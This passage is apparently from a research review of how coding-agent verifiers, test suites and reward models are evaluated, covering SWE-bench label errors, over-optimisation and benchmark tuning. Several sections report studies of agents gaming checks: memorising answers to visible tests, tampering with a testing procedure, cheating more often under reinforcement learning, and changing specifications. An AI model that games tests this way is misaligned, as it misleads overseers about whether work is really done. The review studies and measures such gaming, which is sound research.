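The hidden tests also accept wrong patches. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu et al., 2025) used a language model to write extra tests, then ran them on the developer's fix and on agents' patches that had already passed. Whenever the results differed, two of the researchers decided whether the original tests were too weak. One issue requires a curve-fitting function to handle missing data in *x* and *y*. The original test covers only rows where both values are missing, so it accepts a patch that raises an error when *x* alone is missing.

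The extra tests exposed weak testing in 26 issues of SWE-bench Verified. Of the 584 agent patches that had passed on those issues, 92 (15.7%) failed the new tests. Another 79 verdicts were wrong because the program that reads the benchmark's test logs misread them, for example by taking a line of description for the name of a test. Correcting both problems changed 169 verdicts on SWE-bench Verified and 176 on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of 300 issues.

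*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) later found many more weak tests by deliberately trying to get wrong patches past them. A language model alters the developer's fix in ways that still pass the existing tests, and three models vote on whether each altered version behaves the same as the original. If they decide it behaves differently, the system writes a test to reject it. If they decide it behaves the same but a test rejects it, the system loosens that test. The method strengthened the tests for 251 of the 500 issues, and the new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 passing patches by 30 leading agents (19.8%). The top agent's resolve rate fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first to fifth.

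Some of these rejections are open to dispute. The paper's main example is a Django issue, a request to pass a database password through an environment variable. The new test uses a password that isn't a string, and 25 patches fail because they don't convert it. The paper's summary of the issue doesn't mention such passwords, so one could argue that the test is too strict.

Other estimates of how many passing patches are wrong range widely. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites an average of 7.8% for three systems on SWE-bench Verified. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, found 26.1% among 1,854 patches for SWE-Gym, a collection of training issues. They counted a patch as wrong only if two language models judged it wrong and a script showed that it changed behaviour the developer's fix left alone. They could not settle another 37.3%, so the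 true share may be higher. However, the patches came from a fairly small model, and stronger models may make fewer such mistakes.

### When tests reject correct patches

The tests in these benchmarks come from developers' code changes. Developers write them to check a particular fix, and the tests may depend on names or messages that nobody could guess from the issue.

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified examined the 27.6% of issues that models often failed. At least 59.4% of those issues had tests that reject correct patches, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark. Because the audit covered only issues that models often failed, it provides little evidence about tests that accept incorrect patches.

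OpenAI then audited the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, which it had recommended as a replacement. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. Agents investigated these, and a researcher who reviewed their findings judged 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). A separate review of each flagged task by five engineers found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

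The faults include tests that are too strict or too weak, and instructions that are misleading or omit something the tests require. The two reviews disagreed most about weak tests, which the engineers named as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both figures could be undercounts.

The audit of SWE-Gym by Zhang and colleagues gives the most direct evidence of strict tests, because it required a demonstration for each one:

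1. Two language models examined every assertion, meaning each single check within a test, and flagged any that might reject a correct patch.
2. For each flagged assertion, a coding agent wrote a patch that followed the issue but differed from the developer's fix in the suspect detail.
3. The agent ran the tests on this patch. The audit counted an error only if the flagged assertion rejected it and the model behind it still considered it a reasonable reading of the issue.

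Of 2,001 tasks, 1,091 (55%) had at least one such test. In one task, the test calls a private method that the issue never names. Where possible, Zhang and colleagues added the missing requirement to the issue. On average, the model they were training then solved each repaired task 2.1 more times in eight attempts, while its results on unchanged tasks stayed the same. For one task, adding one sentence raised its successes from zero to seven.

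Pan and colleagues took the training attempts for their reward model from SWE-Gym, so some of the 1,318 attempts they labelled unsuccessful were probably correct. The 55% figure doesn't mean that 55% of the labels are wrong, though, since a patch may happen to match the detail the test requires.

Tests that reject correct patches are more common among the issues that look hardest. In a sample of the original tasks, 74% of those the model never solved had such a test, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. A verifier may therefore appear weak on hard issues partly because the tests mislabel correct patches.

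### What label errors do to a score

Suppose a verifier judges 90% of held-out patches correctly, and 10% of the labels are wrong at random. The verifier agrees with the label when both are right or both are wrong:

measured accuracy = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

For a true accuracy *a* and a label error rate *e*, the measured accuracy is a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e. Solving for *a* gives a correction:

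a = (measured accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e) = (0.82 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.90

Random label errors also make verifiers harder to tell apart. Verifiers with true accuracies of 90% and 80% would score 82% and 74%, so a 10-point difference shrinks to 8. Detecting the smaller difference takes roughly 1.6 times as many patches.

The correction assumes that the verifier's mistakes are unrelated to the label errors. If they are related, the same verifier can get a very different score:

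| Patches the verifier misjudges | True accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 90% |
| A random 10% | 90% | 82% |
| Exactly the 10% with wrong labels | 90% | 100% |
| 10% that all have correct labels | 90% | 80% |

When 10% of the labels are wrong, a verifier that has learned the tests' mistakes scores 100%, while a perfect verifier scores 90%. Measured accuracy can differ from true accuracy by at most the label error rate, here 10 points in either direction. If 20% of the labels were wrong, a verifier with a measured accuracy of 85% could have a true accuracy anywhere from 65% to 95%. It could not be perfect, because a perfect verifier would score exactly 80%.

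A verifier could learn such mistakes without seeing any tests. As in the squaring example, labels from narrow tests can teach it to approve narrow patches.

Label errors also affect precision and the false acceptance rate. Suppose 40 of 100 patches pass the tests, 10 of those 40 are wrong, and every patch that fails is wrong. A verifier that reproduces the test results exactly has a measured precision of 100% and a measured false acceptance rate of zero. Its true precision is 75%, and it accepts 10 of the 70 wrong patches, or 14%. A perfect verifier would accept only the 30 correct patches, so it would seem to miss a quarter of the 40 patches labeled correct. Tests that are too strict lower measured precision, because correct patches that fail them count as false acceptances when a verifier accepts them.

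### Why the gap doesn't reveal shared errors

The tuning labels and the held-out labels usually come from the same kind of test. A verifier that has learned the labelling errors these tests produce will score 100% on both sets in the example above, and the generalisation gap will be zero. Splitting the patches by bug, repository or date does not prevent this. The code in a new repository is different, but its developers also write tests to check their own fixes.

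Unlike shared systematic errors, which conceal a verifier's mistakes, random label errors exaggerate overfitting by widening the gap between tuning and held-out accuracy. Suppose 10% of labels are wrong at random, and a model memorises every tuning label but is truly right about 90% of new patches. It scores 100% on the tuning set and 82% on the held-out set, a gap of 18 points. With perfect labels, the gap would have been 10 points.

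The same problem complicates experiments on whether better labels help. Zhang and colleagues trained policies on 512 original tasks and on 512 audited tasks of matched difficulty. Training on the audited tasks raised the resolve rate by 2.4 points on issues from SWE-bench Verified and by 2.7 points on SWE-bench Pro. Adding tests that caught a quarter of the wrong patches that had been passing produced no further detectable gain. The lack of a further gain would be weak evidence by itself, because the benchmarks' own tests also accept wrong patches and might not detect an improvement.

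Zhang and colleagues strengthened the result by also applying the added tests to patches from the policy trained without them. The tests lowered that policy's reward by about as much as they had lowered the other policy's reward during training. So the policy trained with the stricter tests had apparently not learned to avoid the mistakes they catch.

### Added tests, human review and a second suite

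Added tests can only turn a pass into a fail, because a patch must pass all of them. They catch wrong patches that the original suite accepted, but they can't fix the label of a correct patch that it rejected, and a badly written test will reject more correct patches. Adding tests is also cheap. Generating them for UTBoost cost $1.60 per issue, and running them took 300 hours on rented machines. However, the method works only on issues that some agent has already solved, which made up 81.6% of SWE-bench Verified at the time.

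Zhang and colleagues rewrote issues to address overly strict tests, but only 184 of 588 attempts succeeded. If a verifier's held-out set includes rewritten issues, a fair test also needs new patches, because the existing ones were written for the old wording.

Human reviewers can catch both kinds of error, including faults that nobody thought to test for, but human review is expensive and far from infallible. OpenAI needed 1,430 reviews to have five engineers check each of 286 tasks. The later audits found weak and strict tests in SWE-bench Verified even though 93 developers had already reviewed it. When two of the SWE-Gym audit's authors independently reviewed 15 patches that the audit had classed as wrong, one agreed about 10 and the other about 12.

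The median program provides another example. GenProg's second patch for it returns the median for every input. The patch keeps the student's checks for equal numbers, which are right because when two of three numbers are equal, that number is the median. Smith and colleagues, however, call those checks incorrect.

A second test suite, kept separate from the first, gives each patch another label, and disagreements between the two suites show roughly how common label errors are. The more the suites' mistakes overlap, the less the second one helps. If each suite accepts 20% of wrong patches, only 4% of wrong patches will pass both when the mistakes are unrelated, but 20% will when both suites miss the same errors.

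Motwani and colleagues say that an independent suite never labels a correct patch as wrong. That is true only if the developer's version always produces the one acceptable output, and they acknowledge that their suites may be biased towards patches that behave like the developer's. Good suites are also hard to generate. They required each suite to cover every line of the methods that the developer changed and at least 80% of the changed classes, and could generate such suites for only 71 of 106 bugs.

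| Remedy | What it catches | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added tests | Wrong patches that passed | Correct patches that failed | Computing, and people to check the new tests |
| Human review | Both kinds of error | Subtle faults, and cases where reviewers disagree | Skilled time for every patch or task |
| Second independent suite | Wrong patches that passed, and possible strict tests where the suites disagree | Errors common to both suites | A specification or reference fix, and good coverage |

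Labels from merged pull requests or surviving code don't depend on tests, but they are noisy in other ways.

A developer who has time to review only some patches might start with those where the verifier and the label disagree. This works well when label errors are random. In the first example, they would disagree on 18% of patches, and correcting those labels would bring the measured accuracy to 91%, close to the true 90%. But if the verifier has learned the label errors, there are no disagreements to review, and its score stays at 100%. To find those errors, the developer has to review a random sample that includes patches where the verifier and the label agree. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a random sample of 200 patches would estimate that rate with a standard error of about 2 points.

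## Does a held-out score still hold once a system is optimised against the verifier?

Even with perfect labels, a held-out score measures the verifier only on the patches in the held-out set. A system that submits the highest-scoring of many patches, or trains its policy on the verifier's scores, concentrates on patches that the verifier rates highly. Some of these are correct, and others are incorrect patches that the verifier has overrated. Over-optimisation occurs when further optimisation increases the number of overrated patches faster than the number of correct ones.

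### One patch in a thousand

Suppose half of a policy's patches are correct, and a verifier ranks every correct patch above every wrong one, except that one patch in 1,000 is wrong but gets the top score. The verifier's AUC is 0.998. A held-out set of 500 patches has a 61% chance of containing no such patch, and a single one lowers the accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points.

The chance that a pool of N candidates contains at least one of these patches is 1 − 0.999^N. Whenever the pool contains one, the system submits a wrong patch.

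| Candidates per issue | Chance of a wrong patch with the top score | Best@N |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 50% |
| 8 | 0.8% | 99% |
| 100 | 10% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 37% |
| 5,000 | 99% | 1% |

With 1,000 candidates, choosing the one this nearly perfect verifier scores highest does worse than choosing at random. The verifier gives that candidate the same wrong score every time, so scoring it again doesn't correct the error, as it would if the score were high by chance.

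Reinforcement learning also runs into the verifier's rare mistakes. Suppose one patch in 1,000 is wrong but earns the top reward. At that rate, a run of 500 updates with 128 patches each produces 64,000 patches, about 64 of them wrong in this way. Training then makes similar patches more likely, so their share rises above one in 1,000.

### A proxy model and a gold model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) measured this pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, before coding agents were common. To make true quality practical to measure throughout training, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, in place of human judgement. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's preferences, then optimised policies against the proxies alone. The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score peaked and then fell,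 both when they chose the best of N answers and when they used reinforcement learning.

For best of N, a simple curve fitted the gold score:

gain in gold score = d × (α − β × d), where d = √(ln N − (N − 1)/N)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the output distribution after selection and the original policy's. α sets the proxy's initial benefit, and β sets how quickly its errors reduce that benefit as d grows. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the gain would peak at 1.25 with about 1,400 candidates and fall to 1.16 by 60,000. Best of N over-optimises slowly because d grows slowly with N, whereas reinforcement learning can move a policy much further. Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more comparisons, reached higher gold scores.

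In a newer experiment, accuracy on a fixed set was a poor guide to how a judge would hold up under optimisation. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, used language models to judge creative writing, with a 32-billion-parameter judge as the gold standard. Tuning raised one 4-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on validation pairs from 60.0% to 83.2%. A policy trained with the tuned judge reached a gold rating of 803 but fell to 501 by step 460, when a policy trained with the untuned judge was at 542. Stopping early would have favoured the tuned judge, but its validation accuracy gave no indication of when to stop. The gold judge is itself a model, and it agreed with readers' votes on 79% of story pairs. In program repair, training with one of Shum and colleagues' verifiers collapsed even though the verifier had a good Best@K.

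### Correctness among the highest scores

Since selection depends on the highest scores, a developer can check those directly. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, start from an exact formula for the chance that the highest-scoring of N candidates is correct:

V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) × N × u^(N−1) du

Here *u* is a patch's rank as a fraction, so a patch at 0.99 outscores 99% of the policy's patches for that issue. Q(u) is the share of patches at that rank that are correct, and N × u^(N−1) is the probability density of the rank of the winner, the highest-scoring of N candidates. With 64 candidates, the winner comes from the top 1% about half the time, so the verifier's accuracy on lower-ranked patches has little effect on whether the winner is correct.

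An extra candidate changes the result only if it outranks the current winner, so adding candidates can do harm only if Q falls somewhere as the rank rises. Gui and colleagues call the relation between rank and correctness near the top "tail calibration". Unlike the calibration error described earlier, it does not depend on the scores' actual values.

Whether Q falls depends on the verifier's errors. Suppose half of the patches are correct, and the verifier gives each patch a score of 1 if it is correct or 0 if it is wrong, plus a random error. The table shows what share of the patches with a given score are correct, for four kinds of error.

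| Distribution of the errors | Score of 2 | Score of 4 | Score of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 82% | 97% | over 99% |
| Laplace, with more large errors | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Cauchy, with many very large errors | 71% | 63% | 55% |
| Normal, but twice as wide for wrong patches | 67% | 14% | under 1% |

To score 10, a wrong patch needs an error of 10 and a correct patch needs one of 9. If errors are normally distributed, the larger error is thousands of times rarer, so the patch is almost certainly correct. With Cauchy errors, the two errors are almost equally likely, so an extreme score is hardly any evidence that a patch is correct, and selection approaches random choice. In the last row, nearly all extreme scores belong to wrong patches, so selection is worse than random. Gui and colleagues prove the general versions of these results. In one of their simulations, the verifier ranked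 83% of pairs correctly and still failed in this way.

They then examined 13 existing reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers per problem. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task, the four highest-scoring answers were correct less often than the average answer. All six involved short Python programming problems. With one reward model, accuracy peaked at two candidates and was 5.9 points lower at 32. With three others, selection reduced accuracy from the start, and at 32 candidates the chosen answers were 7.6 to 17.1 points less accurate than random ones.

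Gui and colleagues turn this check into a rule for choosing how many candidates to draw:

1. Label all 32 candidates for every problem, and split the problems into two halves.
2. On one half, subtract the average correctness of all candidates from that of the top four.
3. If the result is negative, use the same half to choose a smaller number of candidates. Otherwise, keep 32.
4. Measure the effect on the other half, then swap the halves and repeat.

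In the six problem cases, the rule raised accuracy by 9.2 points compared with always using 32 candidates. Averaged over all 65 cases, the gain was 0.85 points. Ordinary ranking accuracy predicted where a limit would help about as well as the new measure did, with an AUC of 0.972 against 0.983. Unlike ranking accuracy, the new measure also indicates how many candidates are too many, but only up to the size of the pool it was computed on. In the earlier example, the verifier that fails at 1,000 candidates would almost certainly pass a check on 32.

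### Two studies of verified code

A program verifier such as Dafny looks much harder to over-optimise than a reward model because it proves that a program meets a written specification for every possible input, not just those in a test suite. Two 2026 studies used such verifiers as rewards, and their training curves looked very different.

*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) describes training a 7-billion-parameter model on 618 programming problems translated into Dafny, with another 265 held out. A program earned 1 if Dafny proved it correct, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 if it failed to compile or changed the specification. Before training, the average held-out reward was 0.022. Tan later trained the same way on a stricter selection of tasks.

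| Tasks | Point in training | Training reward | Held-out reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Step 430, best held-out result | 0.595 | 0.581 |
| Original | Step 500, end | 0.752 | 0.539 |
| Stricter selection | Step 120, best held-out result | 0.197 | 0.247 |
| Stricter selection | Step 150, end | 0.090 | 0.097 |

On the original tasks, the gap between training and held-out reward grew from 0.01 to 0.21 in 70 steps. The fall in held-out reward from its peak of 0.581 could be mostly chance, since that was the highest of about 100 evaluations, each with a standard error of about 0.03. The training reward is noisy too. If the 0.752 figure comes from a single batch of 16 problems, its standard error is about 0.11. But Tan reports that held-out reward was lower than training reward on average, so some of the gap is probably real.

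The gap between training and held-out reward did not reveal a bigger problem with the specifications. Tan read the logged answers to five held-out problems and found that some specifications were so loose that a trivial program met them, while others gave away the answer. Both sets of problems had these flaws, and the same verifier scored both, so even the held-out reward of 0.581 overstated what the model could do.

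Tan then had a language model rate 2,334 tasks for difficulty and for the quality of their specifications, and kept 1,149. The training and held-out rewards on these tasks both fell at the end of training. The gap between them was close to zero while the policy was getting worse, so a small gap doesn't show that training is going well.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, report that training reward and held-out success rose together in all their main runs. They trained models with 1.7 to 35 billion parameters on DafnyBench, a collection of Dafny programs written by people, with 626 programs for training and 124 held out when the task was to write code. The model could consult the verifier over up to 20 turns. Its reward had three main parts:

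- **Partial credit.** The verifier breaks a proof into separate obligations, such as showing that an array index is always in range. The model earned up to 1 point for the weighted share it met, out of a list fixed in advance.
- **A bonus.** A complete proof earned 2 more points.
- **Penalties.** An audit took off 1 point if the model had changed the specification, and 3 if it had assumed something it was supposed to prove. Either way, it also lost the bonus.

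With the largest model, the share of held-out programs that passed both the verifier and the audit rose from 66.1% to 93.5%. The final figure is probably slightly too high, because Ma and colleagues chose the checkpoint that did best on the held-out programs, but that can't account for a gain of 27 points. The same model also improved from 67.9% to 92.4% on a separate set of Dafny problems not used in training. On proofs about real Python issues, they report a rise from 56.3% to 100%. One attempt at each of the 109 held-out issues can't produce 56.3%, so that result may come from a smaller sample.

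### Why the curves may have differed

Training length is one likely reason. Tan's run went through the training problems 13 times, and its held-out result was best after 11. The batch sizes and step counts that Ma and colleagues give imply about three to nine passes for the largest model and one to three for the smaller ones, so their runs may have ended before the curves separated.

The specifications also differed. Many of Tan's original tasks rewarded programs that didn't solve the intended problem. Ma and colleagues used specifications written by people and penalised attempts to change them. At the start of training, 10% to 45% of submissions on DafnyBench failed the audit, depending on the model. For the largest model, the share fell almost to zero. However, an audit that protects a specification doesn't check whether the specification correctly describes the intended problem.

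The training algorithm also matters. Ma and colleagues tried a variant that adds a second network to predict the reward, and kept the model, the tasks and the other settings the same. Training reward rose while held-out success fell. They say the second network learned to predict the large penalties at the expense of the partial credit, so the policy mainly learned to avoid penalties. This is the best-controlled evidence in either study, and it means good specifications and an audit are not enough.

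Ma and colleagues also penalised the policy for moving away from its starting point, but Tan did not. In experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, such a penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early, so the penalty may not be a separate explanation.

Training and held-out scores can both rise while the training score rises faster. In another experiment, Ma and colleagues asked the largest model for a patch to the repository along with the proof, and rewarded patches that passed the project's tests. The resolve rate rose from 52.7% to 82.4% on the training issues and from 59.6% to 72.5% on the held-out ones. The training rate therefore went from 7 points below the held-out rate to 10 points above it, a shift of 17 points. The size of this shift is uncertain because the training figures probably come from small batches, but overfitting to the training issues would produce a shift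 in this direction.

### Visible and hidden tests

A coding agent that keeps revising its program until the visible tests pass is also optimising against a verifier, so over-optimisation can happen without any training. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tests for this on 30 large tasks, from a parser for data files to an operating system kernel. The visible tests check each required feature separately, and the hidden tests check features in combination. For a database, the visible tests might try joining tables and grouping rows one at a time, while a hidden test does both in one query. The paper measures over-optimisation as the visible pass rate minus the hidden one.

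Nearly every model tested came close to a perfect visible score. The hidden scores varied much more, and models that did worse on a general knowledge test had larger gaps between the two scores. Even the strongest models had some gap. The agent Claude Code had a gap of 43 to 48 points with each of three search methods. Gaps also grew with the size of the task. The 90th-percentile gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

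An earlier study by the same team, which Zhao and colleagues include as an appendix, reports how often each model improved the score it could see without improving the hidden one.

| Model | 43 tasks in speeding up GPU code | 10 algorithm tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81% | 43% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 71% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 33% |

The order of the models reverses between the two sets of tasks, but the second column is based on only ten tasks and is very uncertain. With more search, the gap between the visible and real success rates on the GPU tasks grew from 26 points after 10 steps to 58 after 100.

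One SpecBench run shows that selecting programs by their visible test scores can discard real progress. An agent produced a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It later produced a program that had memorised answers to the visible tests, passing 97% of them but none of the hidden ones. The search kept the second program because its visible score was higher.

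When Zhao and colleagues added combined tests to the tests the agent could see, the gap on a database task shrank from 35 points to 9, but the gap on the compiler task grew by 25 points.

### Why failing hidden tests does not prove cheating

Zhao and colleagues describe any positive gap as the agent gaming the visible tests, but their evidence doesn't support this. When they inspected the programs, deliberate cheating was rare. More often, an agent had built features that worked separately but not together, which is why one database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones.

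A compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision for another project passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, although nobody had optimised it against the visible tests. It handled valid programs well but accepted many invalid ones. A gap of 14.5 points can therefore arise without any optimisation against these tests, because the hidden tests check other things.

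Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026), in *EvilGenie*, tested how well hidden tests detect cheating. They gave three coding agents 154 hard programming problems in a setting where cheating was easy, and held back up to 30% of each problem's tests. Of the 462 submissions, 14 passed every visible test but failed a hidden one. People who reviewed these found:

- seven clear cases of cheating
- three shortcuts that worked for many inputs but were not real solutions
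- four honest attempts, three of them too slow and one missing an unusual case

The hidden tests also missed half of the cheating. By Gabor and colleagues' counts, the agents cheated in 14 submissions. Seven were the ones above, three failed the visible tests, and four passed every test. One of those four was a correct solution, but the agent had tampered with the testing procedure. Three of Claude Code's shortcuts also passed every test.

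Nine of the 14 cases of cheating came from nine problems whose tests rejected some valid answers. The agents cheated in a third of their submissions for those problems and in about 1% of their other submissions. Besides mislabelling correct patches, tests that are too strict may therefore push agents towards cheating.

A language model that read the submitted code detected cheating better than the hidden tests did. On the problems with sound tests, GPT-5 missed no known case and raised one false alarm. But people only spot-checked the submissions that no method had flagged, so some cheating may have gone unnoticed. The programs were also short, and Gabor and colleagues note that other researchers had less success with model judges on larger codebases.

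How strongly failing a hidden test suggests cheating also depends on how common cheating is. Suppose that 2% of the submissions that pass the visible tests are cheating and always fail a hidden test, while 5% of the honest ones fail because they missed an unusual case. Out of 1,000 submissions that pass the visible tests, 20 cheating ones and 49 honest ones would fail, so only 29% of the failures would involve cheating.

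Rewriting the visible tests with new inputs of the same kind and difficulty can separate the explanations. A program that memorised the old answers will fail the new tests. If a program passes the new tests but fails the combined tests, it has a real weakness that doesn't come from memorising answers.

### What to measure during optimisation

A held-out set collected before training can't contain mistakes the policy has yet to discover. In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), models solved arithmetic puzzles by writing code, and the training reward depended on a test they could tamper with. A separate check of the arithmetic, not used in training, showed whether they had really solved the puzzle. Some models rarely cheated at the start of reinforcement learning but cheated in 80% to 90% of attempts at their peak. They had earlier learned from examples, about 1.2% of which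 involved cheating. Missing every case of cheating would have barely lowered a verifier's score on a held-out set collected at the start of reinforcement learning.

During optimisation, a developer therefore needs fresh patches from the current policy, written for issues outside the training set. These patches need new labels from a check that the policy isn't trained on. Khalifa and colleagues could compute exact answers easily, but program repair usually needs a separately written test suite or human reviewers. Running the reward verifier on new issues isn't enough, as Tan's loose specifications showed.

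If the system chooses among many candidates, reviewers should label both the patches it chooses and a random sample. In the example with one bad patch in 1,000, a random sample of ten has a 99% chance of containing no bad patches. If the system instead chose one patch from each of ten pools of 1,000 candidates, about six of the ten would be wrong. Reviewing those ten would therefore expose a problem that might barely show up in thousands of random labels.

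During reinforcement learning, the developer can repeat the check at regular intervals on the same held-out issues. With one patch for each of 200 issues, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so small changes between checkpoints are weak evidence of a real change. Comparing the three measurements across several checkpoints helps locate the problem.

| Verifier's score on training issues | Verifier's score on held-out issues | Independent check on fresh held-out patches | Likely explanation |
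|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Rises | Real improvement |
| Rises | Levels off or falls | Levels off or falls | Overfitting to the training issues |
| Rises | Rises | Levels off or falls | Over-optimisation against the verifier |
| Falls | Falls | Falls | Training has become unstable |

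## How is tuning kept apart from reported results?

Developers of verifiers for coding agents usually keep the benchmark's repositories out of the training data. But they compare versions of the verifier on the benchmark and report the chosen version's score on the same benchmark.

### What seven systems did

The table below covers six verifiers and one system whose developers followed a stricter procedure. Five of the verifiers appeared in earlier sections, and the sixth is a critic that All Hands AI, the developer of OpenHands, released in April 2025. The resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 60.6% to 66.4% when the critic chose among five attempts that had passed a filter of tests.

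*VeruSteer* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the stricter procedure. Its system repairs proofs about programs written in Rust. When the proof checker reports several kinds of error at once, the system chooses which kind to repair first. It doesn't score patches, but its developers also had to tune a model and then evaluate it fairly.

| System | Training data | Repositories shared with the test benchmark | Data used for design choices | Data reported | Versions compared |
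|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym verifier, Pan and colleagues | 2,636 attempts, 11 repositories | None | SWE-bench Verified and Lite | SWE-bench Verified and Lite | At least 4 |
| R2E-Gym verifiers, Jain and colleagues | 5,700 attempts for the reading model, 10 repositories | None | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Verified | At least 8 |
| OpenHands critic, All Hands AI | Attempts at SWE-Gym issues, number not stated | None, because SWE-Gym has none | Not stated | SWE-bench Verified | Not stated |
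| SWE-RM, Shum and colleagues | About 100,000 attempts, about 170 repositories | Not stated | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Verified, and four other benchmarks for policies trained with it | 20 settings in tables, plus several sizes of training set |
| Agentic Rubrics, Raghavendra and colleagues | None for the main version; 2,000 records of checklist writing for a fine-tuned one | Not stated | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Verified | At least 10 |
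| R4P, Xu and colleagues | 7,599 groups of four patches for SWE-Gym issues | None, because SWE-Gym has none | No validation set stated; comparisons use the test patches | 1,340 patches for 335 issues in SWE-bench Verified | At least 4 |
| VeruSteer, Jiang and colleagues | 342 tasks | No shared tasks, but one benchmark supplies all of them | 69 validation tasks | 273 test tasks | Up to 20 settings, with up to 50 checkpoints each |

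Keeping repositories apart stops a verifier from memorising the benchmark's fixes during tuning, but a developer can still pick settings that happen to suit the benchmark's issues. Pan and colleagues compared four limits on how many successful attempts per issue to use when training a policy. On the 300 issues of SWE-bench Lite, the policy resolved 9.7% with a limit of two and 9.3% with no limit, a difference of one issue. They then used the limit of two when training a verifier and reported its results on the same 300 issues.

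Information about the benchmark can also leak through a prompt. Jain and colleagues removed every repository that overlaps with SWE-bench from their training data, reducing the data from 8,135 tasks to 4,578. But the prompt for their test-writing agent includes example test code for Django, which supplies nearly half of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. They found that the example improved test generation for about 2% of problems.

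Later papers reuse choices that earlier ones made on the benchmark. Pan and colleagues found on SWE-bench Verified that a verifier did best with a mixture of attempts from its own policy and from other models. Jain and colleagues adopted this "best configuration" and reported their own results on the same benchmark. Counting the versions compared in a single paper therefore understates how much the benchmark has shaped its verifier.

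Papers don't always present their highest score as the main result. Raghavendra and colleagues present 54.2%, though a judge model with more reasoning effort reached 55.0% on the same checklists. The standard errors were 2.2 points, so they had little reason to prefer either figure.

Jiang and colleagues instead divided their tasks into three sets before training. They chose the learning rate, one other training setting and the checkpoint on the validation tasks, and kept the test tasks for measurement. They don't explain how they chose some constants, such as the weight of 0.2 on one part of the training objective. They also ran their ablations, which remove one component at a time, on test tasks. This is harmless if the design was already final, but they don't say when they ran the ablations.

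### SWE-RM's twenty settings

Shum and colleagues publish enough numbers to estimate how much such choices might inflate a result. They write that they used Best@K for "model selection", and their appendix describes evaluation on SWE-bench Verified without mentioning a validation set. Their tables compare 20 settings on the benchmark's 500 issues.

The next table shows the lead of the highest Best@32 in each comparison over the average of the settings tried. Where there are two figures, the first is for the weaker policy's patches and the second is for the stronger policy's. The luck column gives the lead expected if all the settings were equally good and their errors had a correlation of 0.8, as in the earlier examples. All leads are in percentage points.

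| Choice | Settings | Highest score's lead | Lead expected from luck | Lead of the setting they adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of successful to unsuccessful attempts | 5 | 0.9 and 1.2 | About 1.1 | 0.9 and 0.4 |
| Whose attempts to train on | 3 | 0.8 and 0.4 | About 0.8 | 0.8 and −0.4 |
| Which collections of issues to use | 7 | 1.1 and 0.6 | About 1.3 | 1.1 and 0.4 |
| Length of record the model can read | 5 | 4.0 | About 1.1 | 4.0 |

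Chance alone could explain the differences in Best@32 in the first three comparisons. Shum and colleagues also considered AUC and calibration, which gave them other reasons for some of these choices. The 2:1 ratio they adopted had a calibration error of 0.08 on the weaker policy's attempts, compared with 0.35 for a 1:8 ratio. Weighing several measures also reduces the bias in any one of them. For the stronger policy, the mixture of attempts they adopted had the lowest Best@32 of the three options.

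The effect of the length limit is too large to be luck. It occurs because most attempts were too long for the verifier to score under the two shortest limits.

If the adopted settings' leads in the first three comparisons were all luck, and all of that luck carried over to the final verifier, it would add about 2.8 points for the weaker policy and 0.4 for the stronger one. The reported gains from choosing among 32 attempts are 10.4 and 7.6 points, so most of the improvement would remain. These estimates are rough. Luck could have added more, because a setting that is worse than average can also win by luck, but Shum and colleagues trained the final verifier afresh on more data, which probably removed some of the luck.

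Shum and colleagues' comparison of SWE-RM with four earlier verifiers on the same patches offers a partial check. SWE-RM beat the best of the four by 7.4 and 7.0 points on the two policies that appear in the tables of settings, but by only 4.2 points on a third policy that doesn't. Choosing settings to suit the first two policies could explain part of the difference. So could the training data, which included attempts by the first two policies but not the third. All three comparisons use the same 500 issues, so luck on those issues could inflate all three leads.

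Shum and colleagues don't give the total number of versions. Their appendix lists training settings for reward models of three sizes, from 30 billion to 480 billion parameters, but the main comparison includes only the smallest. They also don't say whether the training data excludes the benchmark's repositories. One source of that data is R2E-Gym, whose full version includes 3,557 tasks from repositories that overlap with SWE-bench. They don't say whether they used the full version or the reduced one.

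Running all 20 settings on issues that nobody used in the design would show directly whether the adopted settings keep their leads, and so whether those leads are real. Until someone does this, the evidence that SWE-RM helps choose patches is much stronger than the evidence for the details of its recipe.

### A protocol for 1,000 issues

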